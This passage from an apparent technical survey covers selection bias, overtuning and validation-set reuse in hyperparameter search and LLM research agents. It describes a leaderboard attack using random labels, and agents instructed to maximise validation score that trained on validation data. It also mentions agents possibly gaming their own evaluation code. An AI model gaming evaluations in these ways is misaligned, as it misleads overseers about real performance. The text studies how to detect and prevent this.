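where $c$ is the part that all the candidates share and $d_k$ is specific to candidate $k$. The highest score is then $\mu+c+\max_k d_k$. Since $c$ averages zero over possible validation sets, the selection bias comes only from $d_k$. Its standard deviation $\tau$ replaces $\sigma$ in the bound.

How large $\tau$ is depends on how often the candidates disagree. Suppose that for any two of them, there is a fraction $q$ of the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If they are equally accurate, the difference between their scores has a variance of $q/n$. Each candidate contributes half of that, so

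$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}}.$$

Two classifiers with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would disagree in this way on 32% of the examples, which makes $\tau$ equal to $\sigma$. Two versions of the same program might disagree on only 4%. Then $\tau$ is 0.32 points with 2,000 examples, and the bound for 100 candidates falls from 2.7 points to about 1.0.

Differences in quality between candidates usually reduce the bias too. A candidate that is truly five points better than the rest will score highest on almost any validation set of this size, so its selection depends little on luck.

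### ORCETRA

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, investigated how bias affected a benchmark of their own software, ORCETRA, a small AutoML tool that tries standard models by guided random search. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds per dataset, ORCETRA had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets. AutoGluon and FLAML, two established tools, won 21.6% and 10.9%, and the rest were ties. A significance test of ORCETRA's wins and losses against FLAML gave a p-value of about $10^{-45}$.

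The comparison had two faults. ORCETRA scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score, while its competitors chose their models using training data and used the test set once. ORCETRA also checked the time only between candidates, so a slow candidate could run well past the time limit. Its median time was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets:

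| Share of datasets won | ORCETRA | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison, same datasets | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Both faults corrected | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

ORCETRA now beat FLAML on 73 datasets and lost on 62, and it beat AutoGluon on 68 and lost on 62. Chance could easily explain either result. The tiny p-value from earlier had shown only that ORCETRA's advantage was consistent across datasets, and a biased procedure would also produce a consistent advantage.

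Zhang and Zhao separated the two faults by scoring the same searches on 104 datasets in two ways. ORCETRA won on 37.5% of the datasets when it chose its model by test score and on 32.7% when it chose by validation score. Selecting on test data raised the win rate by 4.8 percentage points.

They attribute most of the remaining 20 points to unequal computing time, but this is less certain because they calculated it by subtraction, and the corrected run also changed how the tools shared the processor. An earlier comparison with a 30-second limit does not fit the explanation well, because ORCETRA still won on 78.4% of the datasets when it and FLAML had nearly equal median times (30.0 and 31.3 seconds).

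The corrected run also recorded every candidate's test score, so Zhang and Zhao could compare the best test score with that of the candidate the validation set would have chosen. On 58 classification datasets, the average difference was 0.11 points after two candidates and 0.27 points after 80. The formula $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ had given 1.30 points, about five times as much, mainly because the candidates shared their test examples. It was also higher partly because it gives the excess over an average candidate, while the experiment measured the excess over one that already looked good on validation data.

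A bias of 0.27 points is larger than ORCETRA's median lead over its better competitor in the original classification results, which was 0.10 points. The bias also varied by dataset. In a similar comparison on 79 datasets, it was zero on two thirds, usually because the same model won on both sets, and it reached 3.25 points on one. Win rates are sensitive to even a small bias, because it can decide every close contest.

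Selecting on the test set had also spoiled an earlier check, in which ORCETRA's search beat the best of its fixed baseline models on 87.8% of 1,635 datasets. The search tried a median of 48 candidates and was compared with at most 12 baselines. If all 60 models had been equally good, a search candidate would still have had the top score 80% of the time.

An LLM agent has an even larger advantage if it compares its best result with a single score for the original program. Suppose it makes 100 changes that have no effect on true accuracy. If each of the 101 programs is equally likely to score highest, there is a 99% chance that at least one change will appear to be an improvement.

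### Selecting on test data with neural networks

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, made a similar measurement with neural networks. They took eight architectures for each of five datasets and divided the data at random 30 times. For each division, they trained each architecture with 30 random hyperparameter settings, for a total of 36,000 models. They compared the test accuracy of the setting that did best on validation data with that of the setting that did best on test data.

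| | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | MRPC (pairs of sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in total | 60,000 | 4,076 |
| Average gain from selecting on test data | 0.08–0.18 points | 1.0–1.6 points |
| Runs with no gain | 48% | 13% |

In nearly all the runs with no gain, the same setting scored best on both sets. This happened less often on MRPC, where small evaluation sets and noisy training made the two rankings agree less.

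Selecting on test data raised the accuracy of all eight architectures by similar amounts. Their order stayed the same on CIFAR-10, and only two adjacent architectures swapped places on MRPC. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that selecting on test data does little harm to a ranking if every competitor does it, but gives an unfair advantage to anyone who does it alone, as ORCETRA did.

However, treating all methods the same way can still bias their scores by different amounts. Cawley and Talbot examined the common shortcut of tuning on the first five of 100 overlapping data splits and reusing the resulting hyperparameters for all of them. On the heart-disease data, this lowered one classifier's reported error by 1.01 points and another's by 0.27. They also found that the shortcut hid the weakness of methods that choose their hyperparameters unreliably. Fregonara and colleagues used random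 search with few trials, so their results may not apply to longer searches that learn from earlier scores.

### Overtuning and related measures

Selection bias alone does not mean that the search chose badly. If 100 candidates are equally good, the winner's score is too high, but it does not matter which one wins. Schneider and colleagues therefore define several measures that distinguish an optimistic score from a bad choice.

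Take a search with four trials. For now, suppose that the test set is so large that its errors are exact.

| Trial | Validation error | Test error | Becomes the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 20% | Yes |
| 2 | 16% | 17% | Yes |
| 3 | 14% | 18% | Yes |
| 4 | 15% | 16% | No |

The three incumbents have test errors of 20%, 17% and 18%. Let $\lambda_t$ be the setting in trial $t$ and $\lambda_t^*$ the incumbent after it. After the last trial, the measures are:

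| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overtuning | $\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$ | 18 − 17 = 1 point |
| Relative overtuning | Overtuning divided by $\text{test}(\lambda_1^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*)$ | 1 / (20 − 17) = 0.33 |
| Validation–test gap | $\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\text{val}(\lambda_t^*)$ | 18 − 14 = 4 points |
| Test regret | $\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda_{t'})$ | 18 − 16 = 2 points |

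The overtuning of one point means this search would have had a test error one point lower if it had stopped after the second trial. Relative overtuning is this loss as a share of the improvement the search had achieved, which here is a third. A value of 1 means the search lost all its progress. If the third incumbent had had a test error of 21%, the value would have been 1.33, and the search would have ended worse than it began. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

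The validation–test gap, also called meta-overfitting, measures how optimistic the final score is. It can be large without any overtuning. If every candidate's validation error were exactly four points too low, the search would still rank them correctly. But overtuning cannot happen without a gap, because if no incumbent had one, the incumbent with the lowest validation error would also have the lowest test error.

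Test regret also counts candidates that never became the incumbent, such as the one in trial 4. It is harder to measure because the lowest error on a finite test set is partly due to luck. The differences reported by Zhang and Zhao and by Fregonara and colleagues are measurements of test regret, so they include some luck on the test set as well as the extra error from choosing the wrong candidate.

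None of these measures shows by itself whether a search was worthwhile. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a search that tries a single setting and ends with a test error of 35%. It has no overtuning, because there is no earlier incumbent to compare with. A second search tries ten settings and reaches a test error of 20% but ends at 22%, so it has two percentage points of overtuning, yet it is clearly the better search.

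A team that saves its incumbents during the search can run a simpler check. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, compares the incumbent after 25 settings with those after 50, 100 and 200. It flags a search if a later incumbent has a better validation score but a worse test score.

### How common overtuning is

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of hyperparameter searches to find out how often overtuning happens. Most of the data came from random search, and the rest came from complete grids that could substitute for it. The models included neural networks, decision trees and linear models, mostly trained on tabular data.

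They left out 38.5% of the runs, because no incumbent in them improved on the first test score by more than 0.001, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. Relative overtuning divides by this improvement, so it would be unstable or undefined for those runs. The rest were distributed as follows:

| Relative overtuning | Share of remaining runs |
|---|---|
| None | About 60% |
| Above 0 but below 0.1 | About 10% |
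| Between 0.1 and 1 | About 20% |
| Above 1 (severe) | About 10% |

So most searches that found an improvement kept all or nearly all of it, but about one in ten ended with a worse setting than it started with. These severe cases make up about 6% of all runs, including the excluded ones. The true share of harmful searches may be higher, because the exclusion also removes any run in which every later incumbent was worse than the first.

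The averages hide large differences between the collections. One had almost no overtuning. In two others, more than half of the runs had some overtuning, and more than 15% had severe overtuning. One of these two included many searches with only 500 or 1,000 examples and varied the conditions systematically, so Schneider and colleagues used it to study the causes.

### What makes overtuning worse

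That collection has 14,400 runs of random search, each with 500 settings, and a separate test set of 5,000 examples. The runs cover ten classification datasets and every combination of four learning algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data. Schneider and colleagues fitted one statistical model to whether a run had any overtuning, and another to the amount of relative overtuning where it occurred. Their coefficients translate into these approximate factors, where a number below 1 means less overtuning:

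| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |
| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| CatBoost instead of a linear model | × 5.0 | × 15 |

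More data and cross-validation reduced both the frequency and the amount, as one would expect if noise is the cause. Cawley and Talbot had earlier found the same pattern. When they increased a validation set from 64 to 256 examples, the chosen hyperparameters were much closer to the best ones. They argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a score used for selection, because a bias shared by all candidates does not change their order.

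Overtuning was more common with ROC AUC and log loss than with accuracy, but it was smaller. ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks one class above the other, and log loss penalises confident mistakes. Overtuning may be less common with accuracy because accuracy changes in coarse steps on a small validation set. With 100 examples, a new candidate must classify at least one more example correctly than the incumbent to replace it, so the incumbent changes less often.

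The learning algorithm had the strongest effect. CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had much more overtuning than the linear model, particularly with a single split. The odds of overtuning also rose as more trials were run, but levelled off after about three quarters of the 500 trials.

In the same data, the linear model's best validation score overstated its test accuracy by considerably more than the search lost by choosing the wrong setting (the test regret). With 500 examples and a single split, the fitted validation–test gap in accuracy was 3.0 points and the test regret was 1.1. With 5,000 examples, the gap fell to about 0.5 points and the regret to less than 0.1.

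These figures also provide a second check on $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$. A single split of 500 examples left 100 for validation. At 80% accuracy, $\sigma$ would be 4 points, and the bound for 500 trials would be about 14 points. The fitted gap of 3.0 points is again about a fifth of the bound, though it is smaller partly because the final model trained on all 500 examples before the test.

Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two Bayesian optimisers, SMAC and HEBO, using 250 trials per run. An optimiser that finds good validation scores more efficiently could also exploit their noise more efficiently. The odds of any overtuning were higher than with random search, by about 9% for HEBO and 21% for SMAC, but where overtuning occurred, its relative size was about a quarter smaller. HEBO also had a slightly lower test regret than random search, while SMAC's was about the same.

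This may be because the surrogate model averages over neighbouring settings, so one lucky score affects it less. The optimisers in this comparison used the surrogate only to propose settings, and still returned the setting with the best observed score. Choosing the final setting by the surrogate's prediction might reduce overtuning further.

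## Reusing one validation set for hundreds of experiments

The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ on the optimism of the best of $K$ scores does not cover adaptive reuse. When a Bayesian optimiser, an evolutionary method or an LLM agent chooses a candidate based on earlier scores, the candidate carries some information about the validation examples. In theory, this can do far more harm than testing a fixed list, but researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little harm. A 2026 experiment suggests that reuse by LLM agents may also do little harm, at least under favourable conditions.

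### An attack with random guesses

For a fixed list, the danger grows slowly. If someone chooses $k$ classifiers before seeing the $n$ validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far each one's validation error is likely to be from its true error. Adding up the chances for all $k$ gives

$$P\big(\text{some error is off by more than }\varepsilon\big)\le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^{2}n}.$$

The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows only with $\ln k$. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack that breaks this guarantee. Suppose a competition asks for a yes-or-no label for each validation example and returns the share of correct answers. The attacker needs no model and no training data:

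1. Submit $k$ lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the labels right.
3. For each example, take a majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

With 4,000 validation examples, an average kept list is right on about 50.6% of them. The lists are independent, so the vote accumulates their small advantages. About $k/2$ lists are kept, and the vote's expected score on the validation set is roughly $\Phi(0.56\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. On new examples, the vote is still right only half the time.

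| Random lists submitted | Bound on the average excess of the best list | Excess of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 11.1 points |
| 4,000 | 3.2 points | 21.4 points |

The vote adds only one submission, but it uses the scores of all the earlier ones, so its excess grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k}$.

A well-meaning analyst can do something similar by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated such an analyst, with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 validation examples and 10,000 features. The labels were random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was large enough on both, then combined the 500 with the strongest training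 correlations into one classifier. It was over 63% accurate on the validation set. The score was inflated because the analyst used the validation data both to choose features and to judge the classifier, although checking each feature on validation data looks like good practice. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would have reused the data in the same way.

### How much data adaptive reuse needs

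A year earlier, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, had worked out how many examples an analyst needs to get accurate answers to $m$ questions, such as the error rates of $m$ models. Leaving out constants and the required accuracy, the number grows as follows:

| How the analyst chooses questions and gets answers | Growth in the examples needed |
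|---|---|
| In advance, with exact scores | $\log m$ |
| Adaptively, with exact scores | $m$ |
| Adaptively, with random noise added to each score | $\sqrt{m}\,(\log m)^{3/2}$ |
| Adaptively, but in at most $r$ rounds, with a special algorithm | $r\log m$ |
| Adaptively, with unlimited computing time | $\log m$ times the number of yes-or-no features |

Going from 100 questions to 10,000 doubles $\log m$ but multiplies $m$ by 100. If the analyst sees exact scores, reusing one validation set takes about as much data as collecting a fresh set for every question.

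Noisier answers help because of differential privacy, a property that computer scientists first developed to protect personal data. An algorithm has this property if changing any one example barely changes the probability of any output. An analyst who sees only such outputs learns about the population but very little about individual validation examples, and so cannot tailor the next model to them. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ examples.

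In their 2015 paper, Dwork and colleagues turned the idea into a practical tool called Thresholdout. It compares a model's average scores on the training and validation data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the validation score with noise added and deducts one from a budget of such answers. In the random-label simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. When 20 of the features did carry information, the analyst still found a good classifier. These runs used looser settings than the proof requires. The method also fits poorly with large neural networks, because they often score almost perfectly on their training data and nearly every question would use up some of the budget.

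### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoided the $n^2$ limit by asking for less. A competition leaderboard needs an accurate score for the best submission so far, but not for every submission. Their algorithm, the Ladder, therefore reports a new score only when it beats the old one by a margin $\eta$. If $\hat{R}(f_t)$ is the validation error of submission $t$, the reported error is

$$R_t=\begin{cases}\hat{R}(f_t)\text{ rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if }\hat{R}(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

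If the margin is one percentage point and the best error so far is 20%, a submission with an error of 19.4% gets the answer 20%, and one with 18.7% gets 19%. In the attack with random guesses, almost every list of guesses would get the same answer, so the attacker would not know which lists to keep.

The proof relies on the fact that the analyst can see relatively few different sequences of answers. Errors lie between 0 and 1, so the leaderboard can report only about $1/\eta$ improvements, and its answer doesn't change between them. Each sequence determines which classifier the analyst submits next, so one can in principle list every classifier that could arise and apply the formula for a fixed list. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This bound grows far more slowly with $k$ than the $\sqrt{k/n}$ error that the attack achieves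 against exact scores.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the data. It requires an improvement larger than $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two submissions' losses on each example. They tested this version with 4,000 validation labels and an attack adapted to the Ladder, and the score rose no more than one would expect for the best of $k$ random guesses. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and only a few places in the top ten changed. Because that competition had little overfitting, the replay shows that the Ladder did little harm there but doesn't show that it was needed.

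The guarantee weakens when one entrant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples sufficient to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel agents that share a validation set and exchange results are much like one entrant with several accounts.

Autoresearch's rule of keeping only changes that improve the score resembles the Ladder, but the Autoresearch agent sees the exact score of every experiment, including the failures. The rule also has no fixed margin for improvement, so a change that gains only in the fourth decimal place, by chance, can become the new incumbent.

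### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

These results describe the worst case. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues studied the effect of years of ordinary reuse in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested models from about a decade of research on the new sets.

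| Model | Accuracy on the old test set | Accuracy on the new test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet: PNASNet, found by NAS | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

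Every model did worse on the new images. The increase in error has three possible parts:

$$L_{S'}-L_{S}=\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{S})}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{different kind of images}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the errors on the old and new test sets, and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are the errors on the populations they came from. Sampling error was only about one point either way, which is too small to explain the drops.

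The later, more accurate models generally lost less accuracy on the new test sets than the earlier ones did. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, we would expect the later models to lose the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same images. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of models hardly changed.

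Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. They made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs, varying how many of the paid labellers had to agree that an image showed its class. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it, although every image had a correct label. Small choices in building a dataset can therefore affect accuracy more than years of reuse. The results do not rule out that overfitting lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which would not have changed the ranking.

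### Reuse in 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle offers a cleaner test. The organisers split the test data, normally at random, into a public part and a private part, so both contain the same kind of data. The public part serves as a validation set, giving entrants feedback throughout the competition, and the private part decides the final ranking.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that reuse led to overfitting in 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points, and about as often negative as positive. Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle in 2014 as clear evidence that reuse leads to overfitting.

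Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split between public and private data. The other four had very little test data by some measure, such as 90 public examples, 100 private examples or recordings from only seven people.

The best submissions showed slightly more overfitting. In the four largest accuracy competitions, which had up to 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores of the top 10% of submissions differed by at most about one point. Some of these differences were too large to be due to chance, but they did not change the overall conclusions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. A one-point gap may not matter in a competition, but it is larger than many of the gains reported late in an automated search.

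### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they act on a result only when it clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the information the attack relies on.

Recht and colleagues add that the models people test may be too similar to overfit the test set. Their image networks made many of the same mistakes, which also reduces selection bias. They had little evidence for preferring either explanation.

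Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review several other proposals. Feldman and colleagues showed that overfitting a test set by reusing it is harder when there are many classes, since a wrong answer reveals less about the right one. Zrnic and Hardt studied analysts with ordinary human habits, such as giving more weight to recent results. These analysts overfit less than a deliberate attacker would. Arora and Zhang argued that a successful model usually has a short description. A researcher may have seen thousands of scores, but the description includes only the architecture, the optimiser and a few settings, which can hold very little information about the test set.

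The attack's majority vote has no such description. Reproducing it takes about one bit per random list, to record whether to keep that list.

### A bound based on description length

The argument can be made exact. Suppose the final model depends on the validation data only through a message $m$ from a finite set $\mathcal{M}$, and that someone fixed this set before looking at the data. Each possible message, together with the training data, leads to one model $h_m$. The full list of models is therefore fixed in advance, even though the search chose one of them adaptively. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the chances of failure gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

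$$\big|\text{validation error}(h_m)-\text{true error}(h_m)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every }m\in\mathcal{M}.$$

A message of $b$ bits has at most $2^b$ possible values, so the bound depends on the length of the message, not on the number of experiments that produced it. Dwork and colleagues introduced this argument in 2015, and the Ladder's proof is a version of it.

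### Rebuilding a model from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues used LLM agents to test whether successful strategies really are this short. An agent suits the purpose better than a person, because one can start a fresh copy that knows nothing about the search. Their experiment has three roles, all played by Claude Opus:

1. The explorer edits a training script for up to several hundred iterations. It sees the validation score of each model but not the validation examples.
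2. Each time the explorer reaches a new best score, the compressor reads the record of the search and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens. Software cuts off anything longer.
3. The reproducer receives only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It trains a model without seeing any validation score.

Five of the eight tasks were to predict income from census data, classify synthetic gene-expression data, judge the sentiment of film reviews, and classify images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet. The other three were to train a diffusion model, a language model and a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. One CIFAR-10 prompt specified the type of network, the number of channels in each layer, the dropout rate, the optimiser and the batch size, and ruled out data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule. For the language model, the compressor wrote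 its choices in a shorthand that only a specialist could decode.

The explorers reached 41 new best scores. With 32 tokens, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it at 38 of these checkpoints. The exceptions were two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. With 64 tokens, they did so at 38 checkpoints as well.

Some of these successes are weak evidence, because 5% is a generous margin. Reproducers with an empty prompt reached 91.1% accuracy on film reviews and 79.2% on the census data. The best models in a later part of the study reached 94.3% and 81.9%, so an empty prompt would have passed the test on both tasks. The gene-expression data was a stricter test, because an empty prompt reached only 61.8% against a best result of 74.9%. The 32-token prompts still succeeded there at all four checkpoints. For a language model that scores about 1 bit per byte, a 5% margin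 is 0.05, which is about three times the best method's entire improvement in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison on the autoresearch task.

Bertran and colleagues found better evidence by looking closely at one language model, for which the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. They shortened the prompt describing the model step by step and gave each version to five reproducers. Performance on test data held steady down to 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the prompt no longer mentioned the batch size and two details of the architecture. So the reproducers needed only a small amount of information from the prompt.

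The formal bound is of little use for these prompts, because it treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token prompt gives a margin of about 20 percentage points. Real prompts come from a much smaller set of sensible strategies, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure its size.

### One bit of feedback per experiment

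In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer after each experiment only whether the new model had beaten the previous best. This is stricter than the Ladder, which also reports the new score, but unlike the Ladder, it doesn't require a minimum improvement.

The one-bit explorers matched or slightly outperformed those that saw full scores, as measured on test data for all eight tasks, with three runs per task in each condition. The agents seem to have made little use of exact scores, perhaps because the strategies they were choosing between differed greatly in performance.

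This version gives useful guarantees for the explorer's own models. If the search may run $T$ experiments, the explorer's history up to the $j$-th improvement is just a list of which experiments succeeded. The first always counts as an improvement, so there are $N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possible histories. With $\delta_j$ as the chance of error allowed at improvement $j$, the margin is

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

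Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 experiments and 7 improvements. With 5,000 validation examples and 95% confidence for all the improvements together, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. For comparison, a single model fixed in advance would have a margin of 1.9 points. A more precise calculation for accuracies narrows the intervals further:

| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Largest distance from the score to the edge of its 95% interval |
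|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

The actual differences between validation and test accuracy were between 0 and 1.9 points, well inside the intervals. Where the intervals for an early and a late model do not overlap, the search has made real progress. However, intervals this wide cannot confirm a gain of half a point. (In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a similar count of possible histories to test each change directly.)

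Researchers must set the limits on the number of experiments and improvements before the search starts, and larger limits widen the intervals. Karpathy's search on nanochat tried about 700 changes and kept 20. By the simpler formula, a search of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points for a classifier with 5,000 validation examples, and about 3 points with 50,000.

### Agents that overfitted on purpose

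If short descriptions explain the lack of overfitting, it should be impossible to rebuild an overfitted result from a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and their labels, and told them to maximise only the validation score. For several tasks, they also added wrong labels or made the validation set much smaller, such as 200 images for CIFAR-10.

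The agents soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the test score. The team then gave fresh reproducers a 128-token description of each strategy and flagged a checkpoint if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted by more than 10% | 38 | 0 |
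| Other checkpoints | 6 | 58 |

The check caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. It needs no new labelled data, so it suits a team that has already used up its test set.

But this kind of overfitting was easy to catch. The explorers had trained on the validation examples, while the reproducers did not have those examples and had instructions to ignore any advice to use them. An explorer that sees only scores would overfit more subtly, by keeping changes that happened to suit the validation set, such as a random seed or an odd learning rate. These fit easily into a short prompt, so the reproducer would rebuild the same lucky model and pass the check. The 5% threshold would also miss most of the smaller gaps that ordinary searches produce.

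### Limits of the evidence on agents

Every task in the main experiments had at least 5,000 validation examples. Li's dashcam study had 150 validation videos, so even the one-bit method would have a margin of 27 points after 50 experiments and 7 improvements. The explorers in the main experiments also had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose among them by score. The deliberate overfitting runs changed the instructions, the access to data and often the size of the validation set at the same time, so they do not isolate the effect of pressure to improve the score.

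Claude may also have memorised some of the validation examples in training, since most of the datasets are public. It would then have information about them that did not come from the prompt or the one-bit feedback. Bertran and colleagues point out that the explorers improved gradually and that reproducers did worse with very short prompts, which would be surprising if the model already knew the answers. They also banned pretrained networks on ImageNet. The gene-expression task offers some further reassurance because its data was synthetic.

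A language model can also have learned which techniques work on a benchmark without memorising any of its images. Years of published results on CIFAR-10 have shaped the standard recipes for it, so a prompt that names one of these recipes draws on those results. Arora and Zhang required the reader of a description to know the field but nothing learned from reusing the test set. A current language model does not meet that condition on an old benchmark. Data collected after the model was trained would be a better test.

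The guarantee from a short prompt applies only to the model that the reproducer builds. If that model matches the explorer's, the original strategy was probably sound, but the original model could still depend on the validation data in ways that the prompt leaves out. To get the guarantee, a team would have to use the rebuilt model or limit the explorer to one-bit feedback from the start.

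## When validation gains do not appear on the test set

Bertran and colleagues scored their agents' models on a fixed validation set that the agents never saw. Many research agents instead write their own evaluation code, and may split the data differently between experiments. In such systems, validation scores can keep rising long after test scores have stopped.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) compared validation and test results on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Each agent had one GPU and 24 hours per competition. Each program an agent wrote computed its own validation score, normally by five-fold cross-validation, and the agent submitted the program with the highest score. The medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores rose throughout the 24 hours, but its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

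The team then worked out what would have happened if the agents had chosen their final submission by test score, which no real entrant can see. Medal rates would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points, from starting rates of roughly 40% to 47%. In a further experiment, the agents used test scores throughout the search as well as for the final choice:

| Agent | How it chooses the next program to improve | Gain in medal rate from using test scores throughout |
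|---|---|---|
| AIDE | The best so far | 16.6 points |
| AIRA, greedy version | The best so far | 15 points |
| AIRA, evolutionary version | At random, favouring high scores | 12.4 points |
| AIRA, tree-search version | High scores, with regular visits to less explored branches | 9.4 points |

For the evolutionary and tree-search versions, using test scores only for the final choice gained as much as using them throughout. Those searches had found better programs but did not submit them. For the two greedy agents, doing this recovered only a little over 60% of the gain. A greedy search builds on whichever program scores highest, so a misleading score also affects what it tries next.

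Like test regret, these gains partly reflect luck on the test set, so they overstate what a better selection method could achieve. Measuring gains in medals increases the overstatement, because a tiny difference in score can move a program across the medal threshold. The same caution applies to the team's finding that taking the best test score among the three programs with the highest validation scores raised medal rates by about 10 points.

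The falling medal rate is harder to explain by luck on the test set. When Toledo and colleagues extended the runs to 90 hours, the tree-search version of AIRA began to get worse after about 50 hours. The greedy version reached a medal rate of about 53% and then declined too. Validation scores kept climbing, so this is a case of overtuning.

### Finding the cause

Toledo and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting, but a growing validation–test gap can have several causes. The search may have adapted to particular validation examples. A candidate may have had a lucky random seed or an easy data split. The evaluation code may contain a bug, or the agent may have gamed the evaluation.

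Suppose an agent reports that validation accuracy has risen from 80% to 84%, but the new incumbent still scores 80% on test data. Two measurements narrow down the cause. The first reruns the program with a new seed, and with a new split if the program makes its own. The second scores the original predictions with separate, trusted code.

| Cause | Score when run again | Original predictions, trusted code |
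|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to a fixed validation set | About 84% | 84% |
| Lucky seed or split | About 80% | 84% |
| Bug in the scoring code | About 84% | About 80% |
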